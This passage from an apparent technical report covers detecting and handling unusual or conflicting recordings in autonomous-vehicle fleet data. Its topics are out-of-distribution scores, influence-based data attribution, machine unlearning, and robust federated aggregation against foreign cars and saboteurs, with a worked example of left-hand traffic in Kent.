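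There appears to be no published test of the oncoming-traffic check on fleet recordings, so the 10% error rate is an assumption. The closest method, from *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets* (2022), groups vehicles at the same place by speed and heading. It flags a vehicle that fits no group, or whose group makes up less than 10% of the total. Driving against the usual direction therefore counts as normal if enough vehicles do it. This method would miss the change of side in Kent, because traffic there keeps left, but it could find a visitor who keeps right by mistake.

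### Three ways to measure how unusual a recording is

An operator also needs to find changes it hasn't listed in advance, such as unfamiliar signs or a new kind of vehicle. General detectors usually start with a neural network that turns each recording into a list of numbers, called its features. They then compare the features of new recordings with those of the training data.

The Mahalanobis distance is a common out-of-distribution score for a single recording. If *h* is the recording's features, *μ* the average of the training features and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary separately and together, the distance *D* is given by:

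D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The covariance gives more weight to differences in features that vary little in the training data. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A recording that is three units from the average scores 3 if the difference is in the first feature and 0.3 if it is in the second.

The method assumes that the training data form roughly an ellipse around their average, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. But a fleet's data may form separate clusters, such as motorways and city streets, and an unusual recording that falls between them would get a low score. A version described in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reduces this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest of several averages. The score also tends to miss unusual inputs that closely resemble the training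 data, according to *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

To compare whole batches of recordings, the operator can train a classifier to tell them apart. It learns from part of each batch and then guesses which batch the remaining recordings came from. An accuracy of 50% means that it can't tell. If *a* is the best accuracy any classifier could reach on equally large batches, then:

total variation distance = 2a − 1

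This distance is the largest possible difference between the two batches in the share of recordings that fall into any one category. It is 0 for identical batches and 1 for batches with nothing in common. A real classifier may overlook some differences, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance, and a small test adds noise. With 200 test recordings, a classifier that had learned nothing could easily score between 43% and 57%. With 20,000, that range narrows to within one percentage point of 50%.

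Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares batches without training a classifier. It uses a function *k* that measures how similar two recordings are, and checks whether recordings resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here *x* and *x′* come from one batch and *y* and *y′* from the other. In a simple example, *k* is 1 if two recordings show driving on the same side and 0 if they don't. If the first batch is all French and a share *p* of the second is British, the formula gives MMD² = 2p². This is 2 if the second batch is all British, 0.02 if a tenth of it is and 0.0002 if a hundredth is. An operator looking for a single car in Britain should therefore test each car's recordings separately, because pooling them with those of 99 cars in France would almost hide the difference.

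All these results depend on the features. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found large differences in performance between feature networks, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests that compare two batches. Engineers often train image networks on randomly flipped pictures, which teaches the networks to give a scene and its mirror image similar features. Such features could hide the difference between right-hand traffic in France and left-hand traffic in Britain.

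### How well do the detectors work on driving data?

In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the classifier test to logs from real road tests. They reduced each scene to 64 numbers and kept the driving software version fixed. The classifier distinguished two weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and two regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. By the formula above, the regions differed about five times as much as the weeks.

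The classifier can also help explain a difference. Lu and colleagues looked for groups of similar scenes that it consistently assigned to one week. They found more U-turns after a change of test route, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that made the cars slow down. An operator could use the same method to find roadworks missing from its table. The method is sensitive to its settings. When the researchers described each scene with 128 numbers instead of 64, the classifier still detected an overall difference, but they found no groups that explained it.

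Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitored a model that predicts other vehicles' paths. Their detector uses MMD to compare short runs of prediction errors with normal ones, and adds up the differences over time like the drift detector in the last section. The table gives the false-alarm rate when each method is set to detect 95% of unusual cases:

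| Dataset | Guo and Su's detector | Best older method tested |
|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorway) | 24% | 36% |
| nuScenes (mixed city traffic) | 31% | 43% |
| ApolloScape (dense city traffic) | 39% | 51% |

A false-alarm rate of 31% would cause problems in a large fleet. If 100 of 10,000 recordings were unusual, the detector would find 95 of them and raise about 3,070 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. It could still help staff decide which recordings to review first, but it is too inaccurate to be used for deleting data automatically.

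Better image features may help detect unusual data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) took features from large, general-purpose image networks and estimated how common each combination of features was in the training images. This method detected unusual images better than the older detectors they tried. The unusual images included foggy scenes and unfamiliar objects on the road, in some cases added by computer.

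Complex images seem to make gradual changes harder to notice. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated earlier tests in which examples of one class were removed from a batch of 1,000 images. MMD detected the change 60% of the time with handwritten digits but only 27% with small colour photographs. A similar change in fleet data would be a month with unusually few cyclists.

None of these studies measures how reliably a general detector separates left-hand from right-hand traffic. Separating them should be easy if the features include the position of oncoming vehicles, but then the simpler check would also work.

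### Why unusual doesn't mean harmful

Fleets collect data partly to find rare events, and these also get high out-of-distribution scores. A filter that deletes everything unusual would remove the Kent recordings, but it would also remove recordings of fallen trees, overturned lorries and escaped horses, which are the most useful for training the model.

A score based on images can also miss the recordings that do the most harm:

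| Recording | Likely score | Likely effect if added without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen tree on a road near Lyon | High | Helpful |
| Busy high street in Kent | High | Mostly harmless, because the scene shows the country |
| Empty, unmarked lane in Kent | Low | Conflicts with French driving |
| Driver in France keeping left by mistake | Low until other cars appear | Harmful |

The empty lane gets a low score because it looks like a French one. The score measures a change in P(x), how often such scenes occur, while the conflict is in P(y | x), the correct action in a given scene. To find the conflict, the operator has to compare the model's plan with the driver's path. On this lane, the French model's plan would be 3.5 metres away from the British driver's path. But the model may also make a large error at the fallen tree, which the driver steers around. A large error shows that the model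 could learn something new from the recording, which may be good or bad.

Statistical tests between batches have a similar limit. With millions of recordings, a test will find some difference between almost any two weeks of data, but *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) points out that a model can perform well on data that differ from its training data if the difference is small enough.

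Discarding foreign data can make a model perform worse. Yasarla and colleagues gained more from the most uncertain Singapore recordings than from a random selection. In Demmler and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on Stuttgart predicted traffic in Sunnyvale better than one trained on Sunnyvale's own, smaller dataset. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) found that a mixture of nuPlan and Argoverse 2 gave better results on new Argoverse 2 scenes than an equal amount of nuPlan data alone. Because the mixture included other Argoverse 2 data, this shows what an operator would lose by removing the smaller source, but not that variety helps in an entirely new place.

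### Estimating what a recording does to the model

To find out whether a recording is harmful, the operator could train the model once with it and once without it, then test both versions in France and Britain. Doing this for every recording is impossible in practice, but data attribution estimates the result from a single trained model.

The usual tool is the influence function, which *TUCO* (2026) uses to choose simulated training examples for robots. It calculates how the error on a test set would change if one recording counted slightly more in training:

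influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(recording)

The two gradients, marked ∇, describe how the test error and the recording's own error change with the model's parameters. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, which affects how far the parameters would move. A negative influence means that the recording reduces the test error. As *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains, reversing the influence's sign and dividing by the number of training examples estimates the effect of leaving the recording out.

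An operator can calculate this twice, with a French and a British test set. Take the unmarked lane again, with drivers a distance *d* from the centre and a model trained to minimise squared error on data with a British share *p*. The influence of one more British recording is:

- in France: 8p(1 − p)d²
- in Britain: −8(1 − p)²d²

With *d* = 1.75 metres and *p* = 10%, these come to +2.2 and −19.8, so the recording harms performance in France a little and improves it in Britain a lot. With *p* = 0, the influence in France is zero, because a tiny change in either direction doesn't measurably worsen a model that is already at its best there. Harm builds up only as more British recordings arrive. Attribution on a purely French model could therefore make the first Kent recordings look harmless. Calculating it on a model already trained on some recordings from both countries would be safer.

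Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, adapted the method to driving planners. They had 208,413 simulated demonstrations and wanted to know which of them would improve a planner trained on NAVSIM's real data. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained planner on 4,000 real scenes that are not in the final test, and record whether it scored above or below its average in each.
2. Calculate a gradient for each of these scenes and each candidate, using only the part of the network that produces the path.
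3. Compress every gradient to 2,048 numbers by random projection.
4. Estimate the curvature from the compressed gradients of a few thousand training scenes.
5. Give a high value to candidates that push the planner towards its behavior in the scenes where it did well.

To check the values, they sorted the candidates into five equal groups, removed one group at a time and trained the planner again. With all the candidates it scored 84.31 out of 100:

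| Group removed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Lowest values | +0.70 |
| Second lowest | +1.41 |
| Middle | −0.05 |
| Second highest | −0.40 |
| Highest values | −1.30 |

The values put the groups in roughly the right order. Removing either of the two groups rated as harmful improved the planner, but removing the second lowest helped twice as much as removing the lowest, so the values are poor predictors of the size of the effect. The changes from removing the middle and second highest groups were small enough to be chance. Removing the highest group mainly made the ride less comfortable.

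Training on the top quarter of the candidates raised the score to 88.3, from 84.8 with real data alone. A random quarter gave 85.7 and the whole pool 85.5. The whole pool also made the planner worse in 32.2% of test scenes, compared with 11.6% for the top quarter.

A demonstration's value for one planner was almost unrelated to its value for another. When Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure for two other planners, the rank correlations between planners were 0.03 to 0.11. For any two planners, about 15% of the candidates in either's top quarter were in both, compared with 14% expected from random selection. They conclude that a demonstration's value depends on the planner that learns from it. Noise in the estimates could explain part of the disagreement. Either way, an operator would have to repeat the calculation whenever it changed its planner.

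The computing needed for attribution is manageable. Calculating a gradient for each recording takes roughly as much computing as one pass through the data, and each planner trained for 100 passes. The compressed gradients for all 208,413 candidates would fit in about 1.7 gigabytes. But Xu and colleagues tested only simulated candidates, and nobody seems to have used the method to separate helpful from harmful foreign recordings. For a whole country, training the planner twice, once with and once without that country's data, would be simpler and more reliable.

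### Choosing a remedy

Once the operator has found unusual recordings, it has five main options:

| Remedy | Suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | The recording is faulty or shows a driver's mistake | Loses rare and useful scenes |
| Tag with the regime | The driving is correct under a known rule | The model needs enough examples to learn what the tag means |
| Reweight | Scenes are too common or too rare, but the driving is correct everywhere | Can't resolve a conflict between rules |
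| Train separately | Rules conflict and each regime has plenty of data | A small region loses what it could learn from the others |
| Block release | Always, as a final check | Finds the problem only after the operator has paid for training |

Tagging suits the Kent recordings best because they show correct driving and only have to be labeled with their location. The tag can serve as the region index of a location-conditioned model such as AnyD. However, a week of recordings from one car won't teach the model to drive in Britain. If the manufacturer doesn't sell cars there and its model has no region input, it loses little by setting the recordings aside, but it should archive them in case its plans change.

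Reweighting suits a temporary change in the mix of scenes. If a type of scene makes up 2% of recent recordings but 1% of normal driving, each example of it gets a weight of 1% ÷ 2% = 0.5. Lu and colleagues used such weights to correct test results rather than to train a model. They adjusted a comfort measure from one week to match the traffic of two later weeks, and the corrected figures were within 1% of the true ones. The method works only if both datasets contain the same kinds of scene, because weights can't make up for missing scenes. It also assumes that the same driving is correct in both, so it can't account for French traffic driving on the right and British traffic on the left.

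Separate training removes the conflict completely but can be expensive for the smaller region, as the NAVSIM results for Singapore showed.

### Testing every region before release

Filters miss things, so the operator should also test the finished model in each region and block its release if any score has fallen. With a permitted margin *m*, the rule is:

release only if new score ≥ old score − m, in every region

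The margin has to allow for chance. If the operator tests 20 regions and each test has a 5% chance of failing a good model, the chance of at least one such failure is 64%. Lowering the chance to 0.25% per region reduces the total to about 5%, but makes real losses harder to detect. Small test sets also make real losses harder to detect. With 1,000 scenes and a pass rate of 90%, chance alone can move the result by almost two percentage points in either direction. Running the old and new models on the same scenes reduces this noise.

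The choice of test streets matters too. *Don't Test Where You Trained* found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within four metres of a training scene. The researchers trained planners on the original split and on a new one that keeps training and test areas apart, then compared them on scenes that neither set of planners had trained on. Planners with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split, while a planner without sensors scored only 1.5 points lower.

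Almost all of the difference came from places where a training car had driven past. For DiffusionDrive, one of the planners, the difference was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. The planners trained on the original split also predicted roads that were not visible to any camera, which suggests that they had memorised the streets.

A manufacturer that tests its model on the same Kent streets where its car recorded training data could mistake memorized streets for an ability to drive in Britain. In France, removing old recordings could lower the score only because the model loses what it memorized about those streets. Each region needs test areas that the operator never uses for training.

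The score must also penalise driving on the wrong side. Xu and colleagues used the score from NAVSIM's second version, which, unlike the first version's, includes a measure of whether the car drives in the correct direction. Even so, a French release test should include empty lanes and car park exits, where a small share of British data would do the most damage.

### When the model has already learned from the data

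If the operator discovers the Kent recordings after training, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without them. The operator can save time by going back to a version saved before the recordings were used and repeating only the later training, but only if it has kept the old versions and a record of which data went into each.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model without repeating all the training. The ideal result, according to *Efficient Machine Unlearning by Model Splitting and Core Sample Selection* (2025), is a model that works just like a new one trained without the deleted recordings. *Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction* (2025) describes two main approaches.

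One way to make recordings easier to remove later is to divide the data into parts and train a separate model on each. To remove a recording, the operator retrains only the model that used it. The system combines the models' outputs to make a prediction. For driving, it would have to choose one plan or use only the models for the local driving side, because averaging plans for opposite sides would put the car in the middle of the road.

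The other approach edits the parameters directly. For one recording out of *n*, the influence function suggests this change:

new parameters = old parameters + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(recording)

This is accurate for a small amount of data but not for a large amount. On the unmarked lane, a model trained with a British share *p* drives at d(1 − 2p). Removing all the British recordings in one such step moves it to d(1 − 2p²), while a model trained only on French data would drive at *d*:

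| British share | Before removal | After one step | Retrained on French data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.715 m | 1.750 m | 1.750 m |
| 10% | 1.400 m | 1.715 m | 1.750 m |
| 50% | 0 m | 0.875 m | 1.750 m |

A real planner has millions of parameters and a much less regular loss, so the remaining error could be larger.

It is difficult to prove that a model has forgotten something. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides the checks into those that examine the model's outputs and those that examine its parameters. A common output check is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a recording was in the training data. *Efficient Machine Unlearning by Model Splitting and Core Sample Selection* calls this kind of verification fragile. It would be especially weak for a week of recordings from one car in a huge fleet, since they may never have left a detectable trace in the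 model.

Another way to check unlearning is to plant marked examples in the training data and later test whether the model still reacts to them. *TAPE* (2025) argues that this verifies only that the marked examples were removed, not the genuine ones, and proposes comparing the model before and after unlearning instead.

Outputs can also be misleading. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) questions whether a model that responds as if it had forgotten the data must have changed internally. For instance, an operator could intercept requests about the deleted recordings and alter the answers without changing the model. The paper argues that a check inside the model should separate the effect of removing the requested data from general changes to the model.

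How much proof the manufacturer needs depends on why it is removing the data. If the driver in Kent has asked for personal data to be deleted, good driving in Lyon does not show whether the model still contains traces of the recordings. If the manufacturer only wants to undo harm to its French cars, it can rerun the regional tests and compare the results with those of the last model trained without the Kent data.

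## What can a server filter when it sees only model updates?

In federated learning the recordings stay in the cars, so the server can't run the last section's checks on them. It receives only model updates and whatever else the cars report. It can often detect an update that is unlike the rest, but it can't determine from the update alone whether the car was abroad, had a faulty camera or belonged to a saboteur.

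### How federated averaging works

A survey by Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, divides a round of training into four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model to the vehicles.
2. Each vehicle trains its copy on its own recordings.
3. Each vehicle sends back the changed parameters, sometimes with added noise to protect privacy.
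4. The server combines them into a new shared model and tests it.

The usual way to combine them is federated averaging, which weights each vehicle by its amount of data. If vehicle *v* trained on *nᵥ* examples and all the vehicles together trained on *n*, then:

new model = Σ (nᵥ / n) × (model from vehicle v)

Suppose one car in the French fleet trains in Lyon and another in Kent, starting from the same model. Both may learn to brake earlier for cyclists, and that change remains when the server averages their updates. But on empty, unmarked lanes, training in Lyon moves the planned path to the right, while training in Kent moves it to the left. These changes partly cancel in the average, and with equal amounts of data they could cancel completely.

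If every car took one small training step before each averaging, the result would be about the same as one step of central training on all the recordings. Cars usually take many steps between averagings to reduce communication, but Chellapandi and colleagues warn that the cars' models can then drift away from the common goal.

The average of models that have diverged can be worse than any of them. In *FedE2E*, Lian and López (2026) trained four copies of a camera-based planner, each on recordings from a different town in the CARLA simulator, and tested them in closed loop. The four models scored between 29.84 and 50.01 out of 100. The plain average of the four models scored 7.05 and completed only 8% of the typical route, while a planner trained centrally on data from all four towns scored 63.30.

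One likely reason for the collapse after one round is that two networks can do the same job with differently arranged parameters, so averaging them number by number can destroy what both have learned. Repeated averaging gives the copies a common starting point each round, and after five rounds the score reached 58.54. Traffic keeps right in all of CARLA's towns, so opposite traffic rules did not cause the collapse.

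### Rules that limit extreme updates

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme contributions cannot move far. Take a single parameter for which five cars with equal amounts of data send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −1.0, the last one from Kent. The final column shows what would happen if the car in Kent sent −100 instead:

| Rule | Method | Result | Result with −100 |
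|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add all five and divide by five | 0.60 | −19.2 |
| Median | Take the middle value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, then average | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The median and the trimmed mean protect drivers in Lyon very well, since the four French cars alone would also have produced 1.0. But both methods give the same result whether the car in Kent sends −1 or −100, because its update only fills the lowest place in the ranking. Nothing the car learned about driving in Britain enters the model, even though it did its share of the training.

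A real model has millions of parameters, and the server takes the median of each one separately. This can erase what only a few cars have learned, even when no two updates conflict. Suppose three cars each learn something useful that the others have not, and send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean keeps a third of each update, while the median is (0, 0, 0).

Krum, a rule from 2017, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. The operator first assumes that up to *f* of the *n* updates may be bad. The server then calculates a score for each update:

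score(i) = sum of squared distances from update i to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

Krum adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the others. In the example with five cars and *f* = 1, each score uses two neighbours. Both updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the one from Kent scores 7.61, so Krum adopts 1.0. A variant called multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, which discards less of the fleet's training.

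### When honest cars disagree

All these rules assume that honest cars send similar updates. In a fleet that drives in several countries, honest updates may form clusters, and the smallest cluster looks the most suspicious. Suppose ten of 100 cars are in Britain, the other 90 are in France, and the operator sets *f* to 10. Krum scores each car by how far its update is from its 88 nearest neighbours. A French car's 88 nearest neighbours can all be French, but a British car has only nine British neighbours, so at least 79 of its 88 are French and its score is high.

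Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, show that a shared model can easily fail to learn from data that only a minority of participants have. They trained an image classifier with ten categories, two of which were missing from the data of 70% of the participants. The other 30% had plenty of examples, but accuracy on those two categories stayed near zero with most of the methods tested. Robust rules aren't always worse for minorities than averaging, though. In a test with handwriting from 3,597 people, most of the robust rules were less biased towards common characters than the plain average was.

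Bucketing, introduced in the early 2020s, is meant to make honest updates look more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, puts them into small groups called buckets and averages each bucket. It then takes the median of these averages or runs Krum on them.

Suppose 70% of the cars in a large fleet send +1 for some parameter and 30% send −1. The mean is 0.40 and the median is 1.0. Now suppose the server averages the updates in random buckets of three and takes the median of those averages. In 34% of the buckets there is no car from the minority, and the average is 1.0. In 44% there is one, and the average is 0.33. The median is therefore 0.33, which gives the minority about as much influence as it would have in the mean.

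A very small minority gains little from bucketing. If 1% of the cars are in Britain, 97% of the buckets of three contain no British cars, and the median is still 1.0. The server would need buckets of 69 cars for half the buckets to contain a British car. At that size, saboteurs who controlled 1% of the fleet would also have cars in half the buckets.

Even when bucketing lets the British updates in, it doesn't determine which side the model should drive on. On a road with no clues to the country, a model that compromises between +1 and −1 steers towards the middle.

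### Can the server tell a foreign car from a saboteur?

A car in Kent with genuine recordings of left-hand driving and a car in Lyon with falsified ones could send exactly the same update. No rule based only on that update can accept it from one car and reject it from the other. The server needs further information, such as its own test data, the car's earlier updates or its location.

Valadi and colleagues use test data. Their method, FedVal, keeps a small labelled validation set on the server, runs each participant's model on it and weights the updates by how well the models do. With the settings from their experiments, and leaving out an extra term for overall performance, the score is:

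score = Σ over categories [ m × 3 × (average error − this model's error) / spread + 9 ]

The spread describes how much errors in that category usually vary. The multiplier *m* is 1 for most categories but grows where the participants' models do worse than they do overall:

m = max(1, (error in this category / error overall)^s)

The server starts the exponent *s* at 3 and adjusts it during training. An average model gets 9 points per category, and if *m* is 1, a model three spreads worse than average gets none.

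A validation set might have two categories of equal size, French roads and British roads, on which the fleet's average errors are 1 and 3 metres. The overall error is then 2 metres, so *m* for British roads is 1.5³, or about 3.4. If the model from Kent is one spread worse than average in France and one spread better in Britain, it scores 18 − 3 + 10.1 = 25.1, compared with 18 for an average model. If the set had only French roads, the Kent model would score 6 and an average model would score 9.

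The same honest update therefore gets either 40% more weight than an average one or a third less, depending on which roads the operator chose for the test. Extra weight can also do harm by pulling French cars towards the centre on roads with no clues.

In Valadi and colleagues' experiments, the shared model still learned when 80% of the participants were malicious. Accuracy on lower-case letters, which were rare in the handwriting data, rose from 32% with plain averaging to 53%. In an income-prediction test, the share of correct positive predictions for under-represented groups rose from 19% to 50%. About ten validation examples per category were enough to stop the attacks on the image classifier. A manufacturer might therefore need only a modest set of recordings from each country, though driving scenes vary more than small photographs.

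All of these were classification tasks, in which the model chooses from a list. A planner instead predicts distances, and its error has no natural upper limit. Valadi and colleagues point out that colluding participants might exploit this to distort the average error used in the scores, but they leave the question open.

Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested defences on such a task, predicting a car's path from a camera image. They simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious, and drew ten at random for each of 30 rounds. The table gives the average error of the shared model over the last ten rounds, without an attacker and in the worst of four attacks meant to degrade the model generally:

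| Defence | What the server does | Error without attack | Error in worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages every model | 3.11 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | Drops two updates at each end | 3.16 | 3.3 million |
| Krum | Keeps the most typical model | 3.56 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages the six most typical models | 3.46 | 4.69 |
| Loss Defence | Drops the four models that do worst on validation data | 3.03 | 4.44 |
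| LossFusion | Combines Loss Defence with a check on the averaged model | 2.99 | 3.09 |

LossFusion was the most reliable, but like FedVal it needs validation data on the server. Krum also prevented the worst damage, but it raised the error by 14% when there was no attack. The increase would probably be larger in a real fleet, because Garg and colleagues distributed images from 14 European countries at random, which gave every simulated car a similar mixture. Cars that each recorded only their own region would produce more varied updates, and Krum would discard more information that the other cars' updates lacked.

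The researchers also set up the defences with the true number of attackers, which an operator wouldn't know. Even so, the common defences largely failed against another attack, in which the model behaves normally until a particular visual marker appears. A validation set without the marker can't reveal this tampering, just as a set without British roads can't reveal that a British update is useful.

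Another approach is to follow each vehicle over time. Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq (2024), in *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, propose three checks that a vehicle must pass to count as reliable:

- Its model moves closer to the shared model over the rounds.
- Its successive updates point in related directions.
- Its errors on the server's validation data don't grow.

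A car that stays in Kent would probably pass the check on direction, because it keeps learning from the same kind of traffic. A car that sends random numbers would fail it. The other two checks could reject the car in Kent if the shared model and the validation data are French. A car that has just crossed the Channel could also fail the direction check, since its updates may change abruptly. A patient saboteur who trains on falsified recordings might pass all three checks.

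Badu-Marfo and colleagues designed the checks for a system that predicts traffic speeds in central Toronto, and simulated that system with five participants. Their results therefore can't show how often the checks would exclude honest cars from another country.

### Sorting cars into groups

Clustered federated learning, which dates from around 2020, trains a separate shared model for each group of cars. A server can group the cars by the direction of their updates or by which model fits each car's data best.

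To compare directions, it calculates the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose each update has a part of length *c* that both countries share, such as better braking, and a part of length *r* at right angles to it that points in opposite directions in France and Britain. Then:

cosine = (c² − r²) / (c² + r²)

If the shared part is three times as long, the cosine is 0.8, and the two cars' updates look similar. As training continues and the model learns the common skills, *c* shrinks and the cosine falls towards −1. The server can therefore separate the countries more easily late in training.

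When the average update is almost zero but individual updates are still large, that is a useful sign that one model can't suit everyone. For example, if the road gives no clue about which side to drive on, drivers keep 1.75 metres from the centre, and the data is 80% French and 20% British, training on squared error settles on a path 1.05 metres right of the centre. French cars still pull that path 0.70 metres further right, and British cars pull it 2.80 metres left. Weighted by share of the data, both pulls equal 0.56 metres (0.8 × 0.70 and 0.2 × 2.80), so they cancel and the model stops improving for either country.

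Grouping by fit leaves the choice to the cars:

1. The server sends several different models to every car.
2. Each car runs them all on its own recordings and picks the one with the lowest error.
3. It trains that model and returns it with the model's number.
4. The server averages each group separately.

A car visiting Kent would probably choose a model that keeps left, if the fleet already had one. But a single visitor can't supply enough data for a new group, and splitting a fleet gives each model less to learn from. Splitting also makes sabotage easier. If every car contributes the same amount of data, one malicious car has 0.001% of the weight in a fleet of 100,000, but 2% in a British group of 50.

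Data from other regions can partly help a region too small for its own group. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of a planner on data from nuPlan's three American cities, without any data from Singapore, and then tested it in Singapore. The average sideways movement of the planned path fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. They describe transfer between the American cities as nearly lossless and transfer to Singapore as partial. However, they trained centrally, so they didn't test grouping.

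Nobody appears to have published a test of clustered federated learning that separates left-hand from right-hand traffic. An operator that already knows each car's region can avoid the problem, as AnyD's federated version did by giving the model the city as an input.

### A model for each car

Personalised federated learning goes further and gives every car its own version of the shared model. Nakanoya, Im and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Federated Learning of Driver Prediction Models for Autonomous Driving*, let each car train its copy a little more after every round. Their main addition is a separate learning rate for each parameter *i*:

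learning rate of i = L × (variation of i between cars) / (largest variation of any parameter)

Here *L* is the maximum rate. Parameters on which the cars agree probably describe something common to all of them, so these parameters hardly change, while the others can adapt to each car.

A simple experiment in the paper resembles the case of France and Britain. Three simulated robots obeyed the same physics, but each used a different rule to decide how hard to push. The model had to predict both the motion and the push:

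| Training | Error in motion | Error in push |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot alone | 0.0110 | 0.0125 |
| All data pooled | 0.0101 | 0.1967 |
| Federated averaging | 0.0102 | 0.2012 |
| Nakanoya and colleagues' method | 0.0102 | 0.0110 |

Sharing slightly improved the predictions of motion, where the robots had something in common, but made the error in the push about 16 times as large because nothing in the model's input identified the robot. The personalised version improved the motion predictions without increasing the push error. Ordinary personalisation, which uses the same learning rate for every parameter, did almost as well here.

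The separate rates mattered more in a CARLA test in which a car had to predict how other drivers would behave during a lane change. The other drivers were programs with five different attitudes to risk, so the test covered differences between driving styles, not countries. The prediction error was 0.01760 with federated averaging, 0.01643 with pooled data, 0.01600 with ordinary personalisation and 0.01160 with Nakanoya and colleagues' method.

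Kontar, Zhong and Ahn (2023), in *Learning Driver Models for Automated Vehicles via Knowledge Sharing and Personalization*, instead hold each personal model close to the shared one. They add a penalty for the distance between the two sets of parameters, which stops a car from relying too heavily on its few recordings. (The printed formula subtracts the penalty, but the explanation makes clear that it should be added.)

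This penalty could be dangerous for a car that has moved to the other side of the road. Suppose the shared model drives at +*d* and the local recordings show driving at −*d*. With a penalty of weight *ω*, the personal model minimises:

(a + d)² + ω(a − d)², so a = −d(1 − ω)/(1 + ω)

With *d* = 1.75 metres, the car drives 1.43 metres left of the centre when *ω* = 0.1 and in the middle of the road when *ω* = 1.

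A personal model also stays with its car when the car enters a place with different traffic rules. A model personalised over years in Lyon would be especially well adapted to driving on the right when its owner drove off the ferry in Dover, where traffic keeps left. To handle the side of the road, a manufacturer would do better to store a version for each region and switch between them at the border.

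### Recent tests across cities

The best recent comparison between left-hand and right-hand traffic concerns perception, not planning. Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar (2026), in *FedCKA*, divided nuScenes among five participants in Boston and Singapore, by weather and time of day. Each trained a network that uses cameras and lidar to detect road users and estimate their positions. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1:

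| Test conditions | Training scenes | Own data only | Federated averaging | FedCKA | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, day, clear | 265 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Boston, day, rain | 125 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Singapore, day | 226 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Singapore, night, clear | 71 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Singapore, night, rain | 13 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
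| Weighted average | 700 in total | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Federated averaging was much worse than training alone for the three participants with the most data, and better for the two with the least. Pooling the same recordings gave the best results in all five conditions, so the foreign data did no visible harm. The losses came from the way the server combined the models. An operator that saw only the federated results could easily have blamed the losses on Singapore's recordings.

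FedCKA averages only the layers that still work similarly in the local model and the shared one. After each round of local training, a participant feeds ten of its own samples through both models and measures how similarly each layer arranges them, on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps layers that score below 0.25 private and sends the rest. In the end, participants kept only about 5% of the parameters private, often in the layers that rescale signals inside the network.

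Verhoog and colleagues repeated the main comparison three times, and FedCKA's lead was much larger than the variation between runs. The threshold of 0.25 may exaggerate that lead, since it was the best of the four values they report. But the worst of the four still averaged 0.596, which was higher than training alone. The participants' models also became better at detecting objects elsewhere. The model from clear days in Boston scored 0.59 in Singapore by day, compared with 0.46 when trained alone.

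The side of the road that traffic drives on matters much less for detecting a lorry than for deciding where to drive. The test also mixes the change of city with changes in weather and light. It can't show whether FedCKA would keep the correct layers private in a planner.

For planning, the strongest recent federated evidence is Lian and López's closed-loop test. Their own method, FedE2E, uses the models from three towns as teachers instead of averaging their parameters. The server has recordings from a fourth town. It first adapts each teacher to these recordings and aligns the teachers' internal features. It then trains a new model to reproduce both a weighted mixture of those features and the driving actions in the recordings.

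The weights depend partly on agreement between the teachers. To keep an unusual teacher from disappearing, FedE2E guarantees each one a minimum share:

weight = (1 − ρ)/K + ρ × (share based on agreement)

With *K* = 3 teachers and *ρ* = 0.5, no teacher's weight can fall below a sixth. The driving scores were:

| Method | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
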